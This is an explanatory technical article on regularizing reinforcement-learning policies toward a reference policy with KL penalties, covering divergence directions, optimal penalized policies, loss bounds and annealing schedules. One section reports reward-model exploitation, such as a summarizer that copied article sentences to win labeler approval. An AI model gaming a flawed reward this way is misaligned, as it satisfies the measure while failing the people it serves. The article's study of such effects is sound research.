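# Adaptive regularization toward a reference policy in reinforcement learning: using early guidance without lasting dependence

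## Reference policies and divergence penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

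People training a policy often already have another policy that behaves sensibly. They can use it as a reference policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy in training (the learner) strays from the reference's action probabilities. Early in training, the penalty steers the learner toward behavior it would take a very long time to find alone. Later, when the learner could do better than the reference, the same penalty holds it back. Adaptive regularization toward a reference changes the penalty's weight, its target or the reference itself during training, so that the learner gets the early help without being held back later.

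Early help from a reference policy matters most when rewards are sparse. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. The result arrives once per match and doesn't show which moves produced it, so a beginner who almost never wins gets almost no information. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft within ten minutes. A proficient human usually needs more than twenty minutes and about 24,000 actions. Even with a reward for every item along the way, a learner that started from random behavior never managed to reliably collect logs, which is normally the first of many steps. A reference policy assigns a probability to every action in every situation, so the learner gets a signal at each step, even when no reward has arrived.

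### Where references come from

One source of a reference policy is an already trained agent. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual environments, then used it as the teacher for a larger network. The larger network chose its own actions, and the teacher supplied its action probabilities for each situation the larger network encountered, so the two networks could have different designs. The larger network needed about 1 billion frames of experience to match the score the teacher had reached after 10 billion. It eventually scored 56.9, compared with the teacher's 39.7.

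When no trained agent is available to serve as the reference policy, one can sometimes be learned from recordings of people. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines behavioral cloning as supervised learning of a mapping from the situations in a set of demonstrations to the actions the experts took. Cloning needs no reward, but it tends to fall short by itself because demonstrations are expensive and usually few. The Minecraft researchers had an unusually large dataset of around 70,000 hours of online video, and they used a separate model to infer the players' actions. They cloned a policy from the videos, refined it on footage of early play, and then trained it with reinforcement learning and a penalty for departing from the frozen clone. The resulting agent crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes.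 When they removed only the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

A pretrained language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and asked people to pick the best of several continuations of a passage. They trained a reward model to predict those choices, then the language model to score well on it, with the original model as the reference. After 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

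### KL divergence and its two directions

All these methods need a number for how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, taken over the first policy's actions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the reference picks left with probability 0.9. For a learner that picks each half the time,

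D(learner ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

With the reference first, the same two policies give 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. Because its value depends on the order of the arguments, KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order needs to be stated every time.

The order matters more when the learner always takes the same action. If it always goes left, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 with the learner first, but infinite with the reference first, because the reference still goes right a tenth of the time and the learner gives that action probability zero. If the learner instead always goes right, as it might if right turned out to be the better action, the learner-first divergence rises to ln(1/0.1) = 2.303.

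The learner-first form is called reverse KL. It penalizes the learner lightly for dropping some of the reference's actions but heavily for adopting actions the reference rarely takes. The reference-first form, forward KL, heavily penalizes the learner for abandoning anything the reference does. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert uses the standard labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL.

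Language-model penalties normally use reverse KL, but kickstarting adds the cross-entropy from teacher to learner, −Σ π_teacher(a) · ln π_learner(a), which equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. Since the teacher's entropy does not depend on the learner, minimizing the cross-entropy also minimizes the forward KL. Older work on policy distillation (training one network to reproduce another's action probabilities) used the same cross-entropy on teacher-generated trajectories. Schmitt and colleagues kept the formula but computed it on the learner's trajectories. The choice of which policy generates the trajectories is therefore separate from the choice of which policy comes first in the formula, at least when both policies' full action probabilities are available at each step.

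For language models, the two choices often go together. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes its own answers and the teacher's log-probability for each token serves as a dense reward. Averaging over the learner's own samples leads naturally to reverse KL, although estimating it from samples has pitfalls. In this setting, distillation differs little from a reference penalty. The training system Miles (LMSYS, 2026) adds a reverse-KL teacher signal to the task reward, and setting the task reward to zero turns the same code into pure distillation.

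*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL in a test on one small language model learning mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the learner's choices more random than was useful for the task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that splits its probability between an old behavior, with share w, and a new one. If forward-KL training uses only examples of the new behavior, the loss contains the term ln[1/(1 − w)], which shrinks as w shrinks, so minimizing it eliminates the old behavior. Reverse KL toward a target that gives the old behavior a share α has its minimum at w = α.

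Much of this contrast comes from the target, so it doesn't show that reverse KL is better in general. If old examples make up a fraction λ of the forward-KL training data, w settles at λ. A learner retains old behavior under either KL direction if its target includes that behavior.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

With reverse KL, the objective is expected reward minus β times divergence:

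J(π) = E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the learner, π_ref the reference, and β the penalty weight. For tasks with many steps, the penalty applies at each one, so the learner maximizes the discounted sum of r − β · D over the run. For text, the log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the penalty reduces to the "entropy bonus" common in reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness. A reference penalty generalizes that bonus by allowing defaults other than acting at random.

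The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short derivation. Take a single decision, where action a has average reward r(a), and start from a guess at the answer:

π_opt(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the guess, measure how far an arbitrary policy π is from it. The logarithm of π_opt(a) is ln π_ref(a) + r(a)/β − ln Z, so

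D(π ‖ π_opt) = E[ln π(a) − ln π_ref(a) − r(a)/β + ln Z] = D(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/β + ln Z.

Multiply by β and rearrange:

E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π_opt)

The left side is the objective. On the right, β · ln Z does not depend on π, and the remaining term is negative unless π equals π_opt, when it is zero. So π_opt is the unique maximizer.

In the left–right example, suppose right gives a reward of 1, left gives 0, and β = 1. Left keeps its reference weight of 0.9, while right's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e = 0.272. Dividing by the total of 1.172 gives right a probability of 0.23, so the policy that maximizes the penalized score still picks the worse action about three times in four. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and a smaller β shifts probability toward the action with the highest reward.

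When a task has several steps, the formula has the same form, but Q(s, a) replaces the reward r(a). Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and continuing from there, with later penalties subtracted. A penalty many steps later can therefore change what the learner does now.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, so β sets how much the reward counts relative to the prior. Because the prior is multiplied by the evidence, an action that the reference never takes keeps zero probability however high its reward. Language models give every token some probability, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *SAGE* (2026) describes the practical result as probability concentrating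 on reasoning that was already likely under the reference, while rarer lines of reasoning become less likely.

Training may not reach the ideal policy that the formula describes. In a task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal reward and found that their policies still fell well short of it after 2 million training episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more difficult problem for answers that are simply right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to right answers, which keep their relative probabilities. A language model can put nearly all its probability on one right answer much more easily than it can match that distribution. The paper therefore predicts that a small β will make real models collapse onto a few answers,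 even though the ideal policy would produce varied ones.

### Trust regions

KL also appears in reinforcement learning in another role, and the two are easy to confuse. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), limit how far a single update may move the learner from its own previous version:

maximize the estimated improvement, subject to D(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ

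The limit is needed because the estimate uses situations that the old policy visited. A changed policy visits different ones, so the estimate is reliable only for small changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually limits changes by clipping. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction the estimate favors, the objective stops rewarding further change. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty.

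PPO also has a version with a KL penalty, whose weight is called β, which can be confusing. Clipping is mathematically similar to a KL penalty. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective.

Trust regions and reference penalties differ in which policy the KL divergence compares the learner with. TRPO and PPO compare it with the learner from before the current update. That policy is replaced after each update, so many small steps can carry the learner any distance from where it began. A trust region also doesn't move the optimum, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero when the learner equals its previous version, so nothing opposes a small step toward higher reward. A fixed reference pulls the learner back harder the further it moves, and training settles where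 that pull balances the reward.

A single training run can both limit the size of each update and penalize divergence from a fixed reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO, which limited each update, on a reward that included a penalty for diverging from the original GPT-2. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that drop the reference penalty but still control the learner's drift from the policy that generated its training samples, so a recipe described as having "no KL penalty" may still constrain the learner.

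### What the penalty is for

People add a reference penalty for different reasons, and the reason affects whether they should later remove it.

In games and robotics, the usual reason for the penalty is exploration. Staying close to the reference guides the learner toward rewards and preserves skills until they become useful. In Minecraft, knowing how to use a furnace earns no reward until the learner has ore and fuel, and without the penalty the learner may lose the skill before then. The learner needs this help only temporarily. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which builds on the same cloned Minecraft policy, uses the penalty to prevent forgetting early in training and lowers its weight over time so that the agent can reach an optimal policy.

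The penalty also helps keep text fluent and varied. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the best policy for a language model is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Nobody wants a model that writes only one text, however good, and neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. In the experiments on style, labelers judged only the style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore part of the task definition, and removing it late in training would have changed the task unless something else rewarded coherence.

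The penalty can also guard against a flawed reward. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, mostly generated by the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable as the learner moves away from them. This risk grows during training, so a schedule that relaxes the penalty over time to suit exploration would remove the protection when the risk is greatest. Collecting new human judgments of the learner's current output is one way to loosen the penalty more safely, because it widens the range of texts that the reward model can score reliably.

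The penalty only partly protects against exploitation of a flawed reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same KL distance from the reference, an explicit penalty let the learner gain more of the proxy reward (an imperfect measure of what people want) but no more of the true reward. Stopping early at a chosen distance would have done about as well. A learner can also exploit a flawed reward while staying close to the reference policy. Even with the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' news summarizer copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons, apparently because copying is quick to check. Lambert considers the reward much harder to exploit in this way when a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, so this reason for keeping the penalty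 is weaker there.

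## How much a given penalty weight holds the learner back

The formula for the best penalized policy shows how far a particular β holds the learner back. Take a single decision with two actions. Action A earns a reward of 0.6 and action B earns 1.0, but the reference picks A 99% of the time and B only 1%. Without a penalty, the learner should always pick B. With one, the best policy picks B with probability

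π_opt(B) = 1 / (1 + 99 · exp(−0.4/β))

The reference policy favors A over B by 99 to 1, and B's reward is 0.4 higher than A's. At β = 1, the learner picks B 1.5% of the time, close to the reference's 1%. This rises to 7% at β = 0.2, 36% at β = 0.1, and 97% at β = 0.05, so most of the change happens in the narrow range between β = 0.2 and β = 0.05. The learner picks each action half the time when exp(0.4/β) = 99, which gives β = 0.4/ln 99, or about 0.087.

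For any two actions, the even split occurs when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference's odds. Multiplying all the rewards and β by ten would leave the effect unchanged, so values of β from different papers are not comparable unless the rewards are on the same scale. The β that gives an even split is proportional to the reward gap, so if A earned 0.9 instead of 0.6, it would fall from 0.087 to 0.022. The reference's probability of picking B matters less, because it enters through a logarithm. If the reference picked B once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, the β for an even split would fall only to 0.029.

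### A bound on the lost reward

People choosing β usually don't know the reward gaps in advance. They can still bound the loss using only the reference's probability for the best action. Compare π_opt with a policy that always takes the best action. That policy earns r_best, and its divergence from the reference is ln(1/π_ref(best)). Because π_opt has the highest penalized score of any policy,

r_best − β · ln(1/π_ref(best)) ≤ E[r] − β · D(π_opt ‖ π_ref) ≤ E[r],

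where E[r] is the expected reward under π_opt. The last step holds because a divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives

reward lost ≤ β · ln(1/π_ref(best)).

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives the same short proof for tasks with many steps. For these tasks, the divergence is a discounted sum over the situations the best policy visits.

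In the example the bound is β · ln 100, or 4.605β. It is far above the true loss:

| β | Reward actually lost | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 4.605 |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.921 |
| 0.1 | 0.258 | 0.461 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| 0.02 | 0.00000008 | 0.092 |

The first three bounds are useless because the learner can't lose more than 0.4, even if it picks A every time. The bound is about 18 times the true loss at β = 0.05 and about a million times the true loss at 0.02. Most of this gap comes from the last step of the proof, which drops the learner's own divergence. Keeping that term lowers the bound at β = 0.05 to 0.0145, compared with a true loss of 0.0129.

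The bound shrinks in proportion to β, but the true loss eventually shrinks exponentially in 1/β. For small β, the loss in the example is close to 39.6 · exp(−0.4/β), so halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts it by a factor of almost 3,000. Müller and Cayci prove more generally that the loss falls like exp(−Δ/β), apart from factors polynomial in 1/β. Here Δ is the smallest amount of return that a mistake can lose. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no better general rate is possible. Their result requires finite numbers of situations and actions, a reference that gives every action a nonzero probability, and a task in which the learner reaches every situation. In a large task Δ may be tiny, because two actions will be almost equally good in some situation. The exponential improvement may then start only at a very small β, and the looser bound is still useful above that point.

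The same proof works with other policies in place of the best one. Comparing π_opt with the reference, whose divergence is zero, shows that the penalized optimum never earns less than the reference, however large β is. In the example, the reference earns 0.604. A large β can still keep the penalized optimum from earning as much as the best policy.

### Actions the reference never takes

If the reference gives B a probability of exactly zero, the bound becomes infinite, because the penalized optimum never takes an action that the reference never takes. The learner loses 0.4 at both β = 1 and β = 0.001, and gradually lowering the weight does not reduce this loss until β reaches exactly zero.

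A policy cloned from demonstrations can easily have this problem. If the demonstrators always chose A, a clone that copies their frequencies exactly gives B zero probability. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) avoids this in tasks with finitely many situations by adding one imaginary observation of every action to the counts. After 98 demonstrations of A and none of B, the clone gives A a probability of 99/100 and B 1/100, which is the reference in the example. This small correction reduces the divergence from infinity to 4.6.

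### Longer sequences need a smaller weight

The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose success requires 100 particular steps in a row, and the reference takes each of them with probability 0.9. Although the reference agrees with the best policy at nearly every step, it completes the whole sequence only about once in 37,650 attempts. Each step adds ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 to the divergence, for a total of about 10.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

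If the full sequence earns 1.0 and every other sequence earns 0.6, the reward gap is still 0.4, but the even split falls to β = 0.4/10.5, or about 0.038. At β = 0.05, the learner now completes the better sequence only 7% of the time, compared with picking the better action 97% of the time in the one-step example. With 1,000 such steps, the even split would be near 0.004.

This shrinkage assumes that the reward for the whole sequence stays fixed as the sequence grows, as it does when a program marks a long mathematical answer right or wrong. If each step had its own reward, the total reward gap would grow with the total divergence, and the same β could work at any length. The divergence also depends on how the disagreements are spread across steps. Two steps that each have a 1% probability under the reference add 9.2 nats, almost as much as the hundred mild disagreements above.

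*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) extends the bound to many kinds of penalty. A Markov decision process is the standard model of such tasks, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. If the penalty at each step always lies between L and U, the policy that is optimal under the penalty loses at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) in discounted return, where γ is the discount factor. For a KL penalty, L is zero and U is β · ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability that the reference gives any action. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the per-step figure, about the same as for a run of 100 steps.

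Penalties for later departures from the reference also count against earlier choices. The learner may therefore avoid even an action that the reference often takes, if succeeding after that action would require many such departures.

### The limit as the weight goes to zero

To see what happens as β shrinks, divide the top and bottom of the formula for the optimum by exp(r_best/β):

π_opt(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(−(r_best − r(a))/β) / Z′

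where Z′ again makes the probabilities add up to one. For a best action, the exponent is zero at every β, so the action keeps its reference weight. For any worse action, the exponent goes to minus infinity and the weight vanishes. What remains is the reference restricted to the best actions and rescaled.

The reference therefore still affects how often the learner chooses each of several equally good actions, however small β becomes. Suppose a third action, C, also earns 1.0, and the reference gives B 0.9% and C 0.1%. The learner is nine times as likely to choose B as C at every positive β, and as β approaches zero, the probabilities approach 90% for B and 10% for C.

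Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate groups of 25 actions earned a reward. The learner kept both rewarded groups at every positive β they tried when trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. When they replaced the reward with a teacher that had seen one of the learner's own correct answers, the learner collapsed onto one group, and no penalty weight prevented it.

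In tasks with many steps, Müller and Cayci prove that as β falls toward zero, the learner's policy approaches the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence from the reference. This can differ from the policy obtained by restricting the reference to the best actions separately in each situation. Suppose two routes earn the same reward and the reference starts down each of them half the time. It then always continues correctly on the first route, but only 1% of the time on the second. In the limit, the learner takes the first route 99% of the time. Lowering β shrinks both the penalty for taking the second route and the reward difference needed to change the learner's choice, so the preference for the first route remains.

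Even when β is exactly zero, the reference still influences a learner that starts as a copy of it. The objective then scores all optimal policies equally, so the training method determines which one the learner reaches. Müller and Cayci analyze the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. In an idealized version with infinitely small steps, an unpenalized learner that starts as a copy of the reference has, at time t, exactly the best policy for β = 1/t. In the two-action example, stopping unpenalized training at t = 20 gives B the same 97% probability as training to completion with β = 0.05.

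Ordinary gradient updates can narrow the choice further. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified language model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. As β shrinks toward zero but stays positive, the model keeps its original preferences among the strategies that its training rewards most broadly. With no penalty, it collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example with three actions, the learner would always choose B and never C.

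Cheng and colleagues also compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct solution routes in equal-sized samples fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those routes may just have been rare in the original model, since a route with a probability of 1% would be missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time.

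### Finding the better action

All these calculations assume that the learner knows what each action earns. In practice it has to try actions to find out, and it only gathers data where its current policy goes. A learner that starts at the reference policy in the example takes an average of 100 attempts to pick B, and has a 37% chance of not picking it in the first 100. For the 100-step sequence, the average wait is about 37,650 attempts. The average wait is inversely proportional to the probability that the reference gives the action or sequence, whereas the tolerable β depends only on the logarithm of that probability.

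A small β can make the learner take longer to try B. Suppose the learner hasn't tried B yet and estimates its reward as 0. At β = 1, the best penalized policy still picks B 0.55% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference. At β = 0.05, it picks B about once in 16 million attempts. The smaller weight would let the learner exploit B almost fully if it had an accurate estimate of B's reward, but it also makes the learner very unlikely to try B and correct its estimate. This is one argument for lowering β during training instead of starting low, though it assumes the learner is pessimistic about actions it hasn't tried.

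*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a similar result for Online DPO, a method that trains a language model on preferences between pairs of its own answers and includes a reference penalty. For some reference policies, the method has a constant chance of producing no near-optimal policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.05 that is only about 6 rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. This happens because the method samples only from its current policy and the reference rarely takes the best action. A reference that takes the best action reasonably often avoids this worst case.

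More careful exploration can shorten the search for good answers, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses a coverage coefficient to measure how well the reference covers the penalized optimum. The coefficient is roughly the number of reference samples needed to find an answer typical of that optimum. It is at most exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. If R_max = 1, this bound is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A large β keeps the optimum close to the reference, so the search is short, but with a small β the search may be very long.

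The paper then proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm in its framework needs at least about as many samples as the smaller of exp(1/(2β)) and the coverage coefficient, unless it collects roughly as much reward data as there are possible answers. In the two-action example, the coverage coefficient is at most about 100, so the number of samples needed would be manageable even with a tiny β.

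A penalty weight of zero can also do badly when the data come from another policy. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) trained learners on simulated control tasks in which a planner chose the actions and also served as the reference. Without a penalty, the learner moved toward actions the planner seldom took, where its value estimates were unreliable. Learners with intermediate weights learned faster and ended up performing better than learners with no penalty or learners that only imitated the planner, and they succeeded in some tasks where both of the others failed.

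### What theory proves about decreasing weights

Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *Homotopic Policy Mirror Descent*, analyze a learner whose reference penalty shrinks to zero during training. At each iteration, the new policy balances three things: the estimated values of the actions, the divergence from a uniform reference, and the divergence from the previous policy. The last of these acts as a trust region. They prove convergence for two schedules in tasks with finitely many situations and actions:

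- If β at iteration k is 1/(k + k₀)², where k₀ is a constant set by the discount factor, and the trust region loosens steadily, the lost return shrinks at a rate of about (log k)/k.
- If β shrinks by a factor of γ² at each iteration, and the trust region loosens fast enough to match, the lost return is at most γᵏ times a constant. With γ = 0.99, this bound halves about every 69 iterations, while β halves about every 34.

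Under the faster schedule, the learner's distance from the set of optimal policies eventually shrinks faster than at any fixed exponential rate. How soon this starts depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions. Before then, progress may not be steady. Li and colleagues construct tasks in which the learner's probability of taking the best action in one situation falls for many iterations before it rises, and it falls for longer when the gap is smaller.

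The final policy gives equal probability to all the best actions, which matches the limit derived above for a uniform reference. The constants in the two rates contain ln |A|, the logarithm of the number of actions, because that is the largest possible divergence from a uniform reference. The proofs appear to work for other references if ln |A| is replaced with ln(1/p), where p is the reference's smallest action probability. In the two-action example, this would raise the term from 0.69 to 4.6.

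The main limitation is that these rates require exact action values at every iteration, including for actions the learner almost never takes. Li and colleagues also analyze a version that estimates the values from samples, but their improved sample count assumes a simulator that can start from any situation and try any action. In either setting, the learner would know about B almost immediately. The theorems therefore show that a shrinking penalty doesn't stop a well-informed learner from reaching the optimum, but not that a particular schedule gives a learner enough time to discover something better than the reference.

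With exact values, there is little reason to use a penalty. Li and colleagues point out that a related method without the shrinking penalty also converges at a steady exponential rate, and that the penalty mainly determines which optimal policy the learner reaches. Müller and Cayci's analysis supports a similar conclusion. With a fixed β, training error falls like exp(−βηk), where η is the step size and k the number of iterations, while the loss due to the penalty is about exp(−Δ/β). Balancing the two gives β = √(Δ/(ηk)) and a total error of about exp(−√(Δηk)). The unpenalized method's error is about exp(−Δηk), which is much smaller in a long run.

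Geist and colleagues obtained the same error bounds with a fixed penalty as without one when value estimates contain errors. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why penalized methods work so well in practice.

### What theory proves about imperfect references

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* does give a mathematical account of the early help. The paper considers a reference cloned from an expert who is close to optimal but not perfect. Its central result extends the bound on lost reward by comparing the learner with the expert instead of the best policy:

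reward lost ≤ expert's shortfall + training error + β · D(expert ‖ clone)

The divergence is the total over an episode, averaged over the situations the expert visits. It shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so more demonstrations permit a larger β for the same loss.

A larger β reduces the experience the learner needs. For a task with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, the paper's algorithm solves the penalized problem to within ε in about H⁵S²A/(βε) episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Choosing β in proportion to the number of demonstrations, N, brings this to about H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) episodes, so doubling the demonstrations halves the experience needed. Learning without demonstrations also takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², but without the division by N. The algorithm keeps β fixed. It explores by treating uncertain actions as better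 than their estimated values, which avoids the problem of sampling only from the current policy.

The guarantee is much weaker when the expert is poor. Suppose an expert always picks A, and 98 demonstrations produce the 99%–1% clone. The divergence between expert and clone is 0.01, so if an extra loss of 0.01 is acceptable, the paper's rule sets β to about 1. At that weight, the learner picks B 1.5% of the time and has a loss of 0.394. The bound still holds because it includes the expert's own loss of 0.4, but the learner does barely better than the expert.

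With a smaller β, the learner can recover from a poor expert. The smoothed clone gives every action a probability of at least 1/(N + A), so even the best policy is at most H · ln(N + A) away from it. Setting β near ε/(H · ln(N + A)) therefore keeps the loss from the penalty below ε, however bad the demonstrations were. But the number of episodes needed is then proportional to 1/ε² again, and extra demonstrations no longer reduce it. β has to be chosen according to how good the expert is, which can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

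## Lowering the weight on a preset schedule

People who train policies can decide in advance how the penalty weight will fall, which is known as annealing. A formula gives the weight at each training step t, and nothing the learner does can change it. The common formulas are:

- Constant: β(t) = β₀
- Linear: β(t) = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)
- Exponential: β(t) = β₀ · exp(−t/τ)

Here β₀ is the starting weight and T is the step at which a linear schedule reaches zero. The constant τ sets the speed of an exponential schedule, whose weight halves about every 0.69τ steps.

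The choice of formula depends on when the designer expects the learner to stop needing the reference. A constant weight makes sense if the learner will always need it, or if β₀ is so small that the lost reward doesn't matter. With a linear schedule, the designer chooses a time T by which the learner should no longer need the reference. An exponential schedule lowers the weight fastest at the start and never brings it to zero, which suits a learner that needs most of its help at the very beginning.

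Designers often adjust these shapes. In *STEPS* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, the weight stays at 0.5 for 10 steps and then falls linearly to zero at step 40. *SAF-OPD* (2026) starts the weight at zero and raises it until the learner has moved far enough toward the teacher or reached a step limit, then lowers it linearly over the remaining steps. *ATOD* (2026), a method for tasks in which a language model acts over many turns, lowers the weight only to a small positive floor, to prevent severe drift, while raising the weight on the reward. *SEAD* (2026) sets the share of forward KL in a mix of forward and reverse KL with a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end. *SEAD* also points out that annealing over time assumes the learner improves steadily, which may not be true if the difficulty of the training problems varies.

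### How behavior changes as the weight falls

A steady fall in β doesn't produce a steady change in behavior. Take the earlier example, in which action A earns 0.6, action B earns 1.0, and the reference picks A 99% of the time. Suppose β falls linearly from 1 to 0 and the learner always keeps up with the best policy for the current weight. Its probability of picking B then depends on the direction of the KL divergence:

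| Schedule completed | β | B with reverse KL | B with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 7% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 36% | 75% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 97% | 88% |
| 98% | 0.02 | almost 100% | 95% |

With reverse KL, the learner mostly copies the reference for the first 80% of the schedule, then switches to B within the next 15%, as the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.05. An exponential schedule spends relatively more time in this range because going from 0.2 to 0.05 takes two halvings, as long as going from 1 to 0.25.

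Forward KL lets the learner start switching earlier but holds it back for longer at the end. If p is the probability of B, the learner maximizes

0.6 + 0.4p + β · [0.01 · ln p + 0.99 · ln(1 − p)],

leaving out a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.4 = β · [0.99/(1 − p) − 0.01/p].

When β is small, p is close to 1 and the last term is negligible. So 1 − p is about 0.99β/0.4, and the lost reward, 0.4 · (1 − p), is about 0.99β. At β = 0.02, the learner loses about 0.02 of reward with forward KL and less than a ten-millionth with reverse KL.

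Under reverse KL, a leftover weight is therefore nearly harmless once it is well below the level at which the learner switches. Under forward KL, it reduces reward by about its own value wherever the reference is wrong, so it matters more that the schedule reaches zero. One advantage of forward KL is that the learner can adopt an action that the reference never takes. At β = 0.1, it would pick B 75% of the time even if the reference always picked A.

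### Kickstarting

Schmitt and colleagues compared eight preset schedules for the forward-KL penalty in their kickstarting experiments. The teacher's network had two image-processing layers and the learner's had 15. The 30 tasks included finding a goal in a maze, gathering food and tagging opponents with a laser. They scaled each task's score so that 100 meant human performance, capped it at 100, and averaged across tasks to get the overall score.

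The table below gives scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames. The "total guidance" column gives the area under each schedule, which is the average weight while the guidance was active multiplied by the number of active frames in billions.

| Weight | Total guidance | Score at 1 billion | Score at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
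| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

Keeping the penalty's weight constant hurt the larger network far more than the teacher's early guidance helped it. With either constant weight, the network scored within 1.5 points of the teacher's 39.7, more than 10 points below the same network trained without a teacher.

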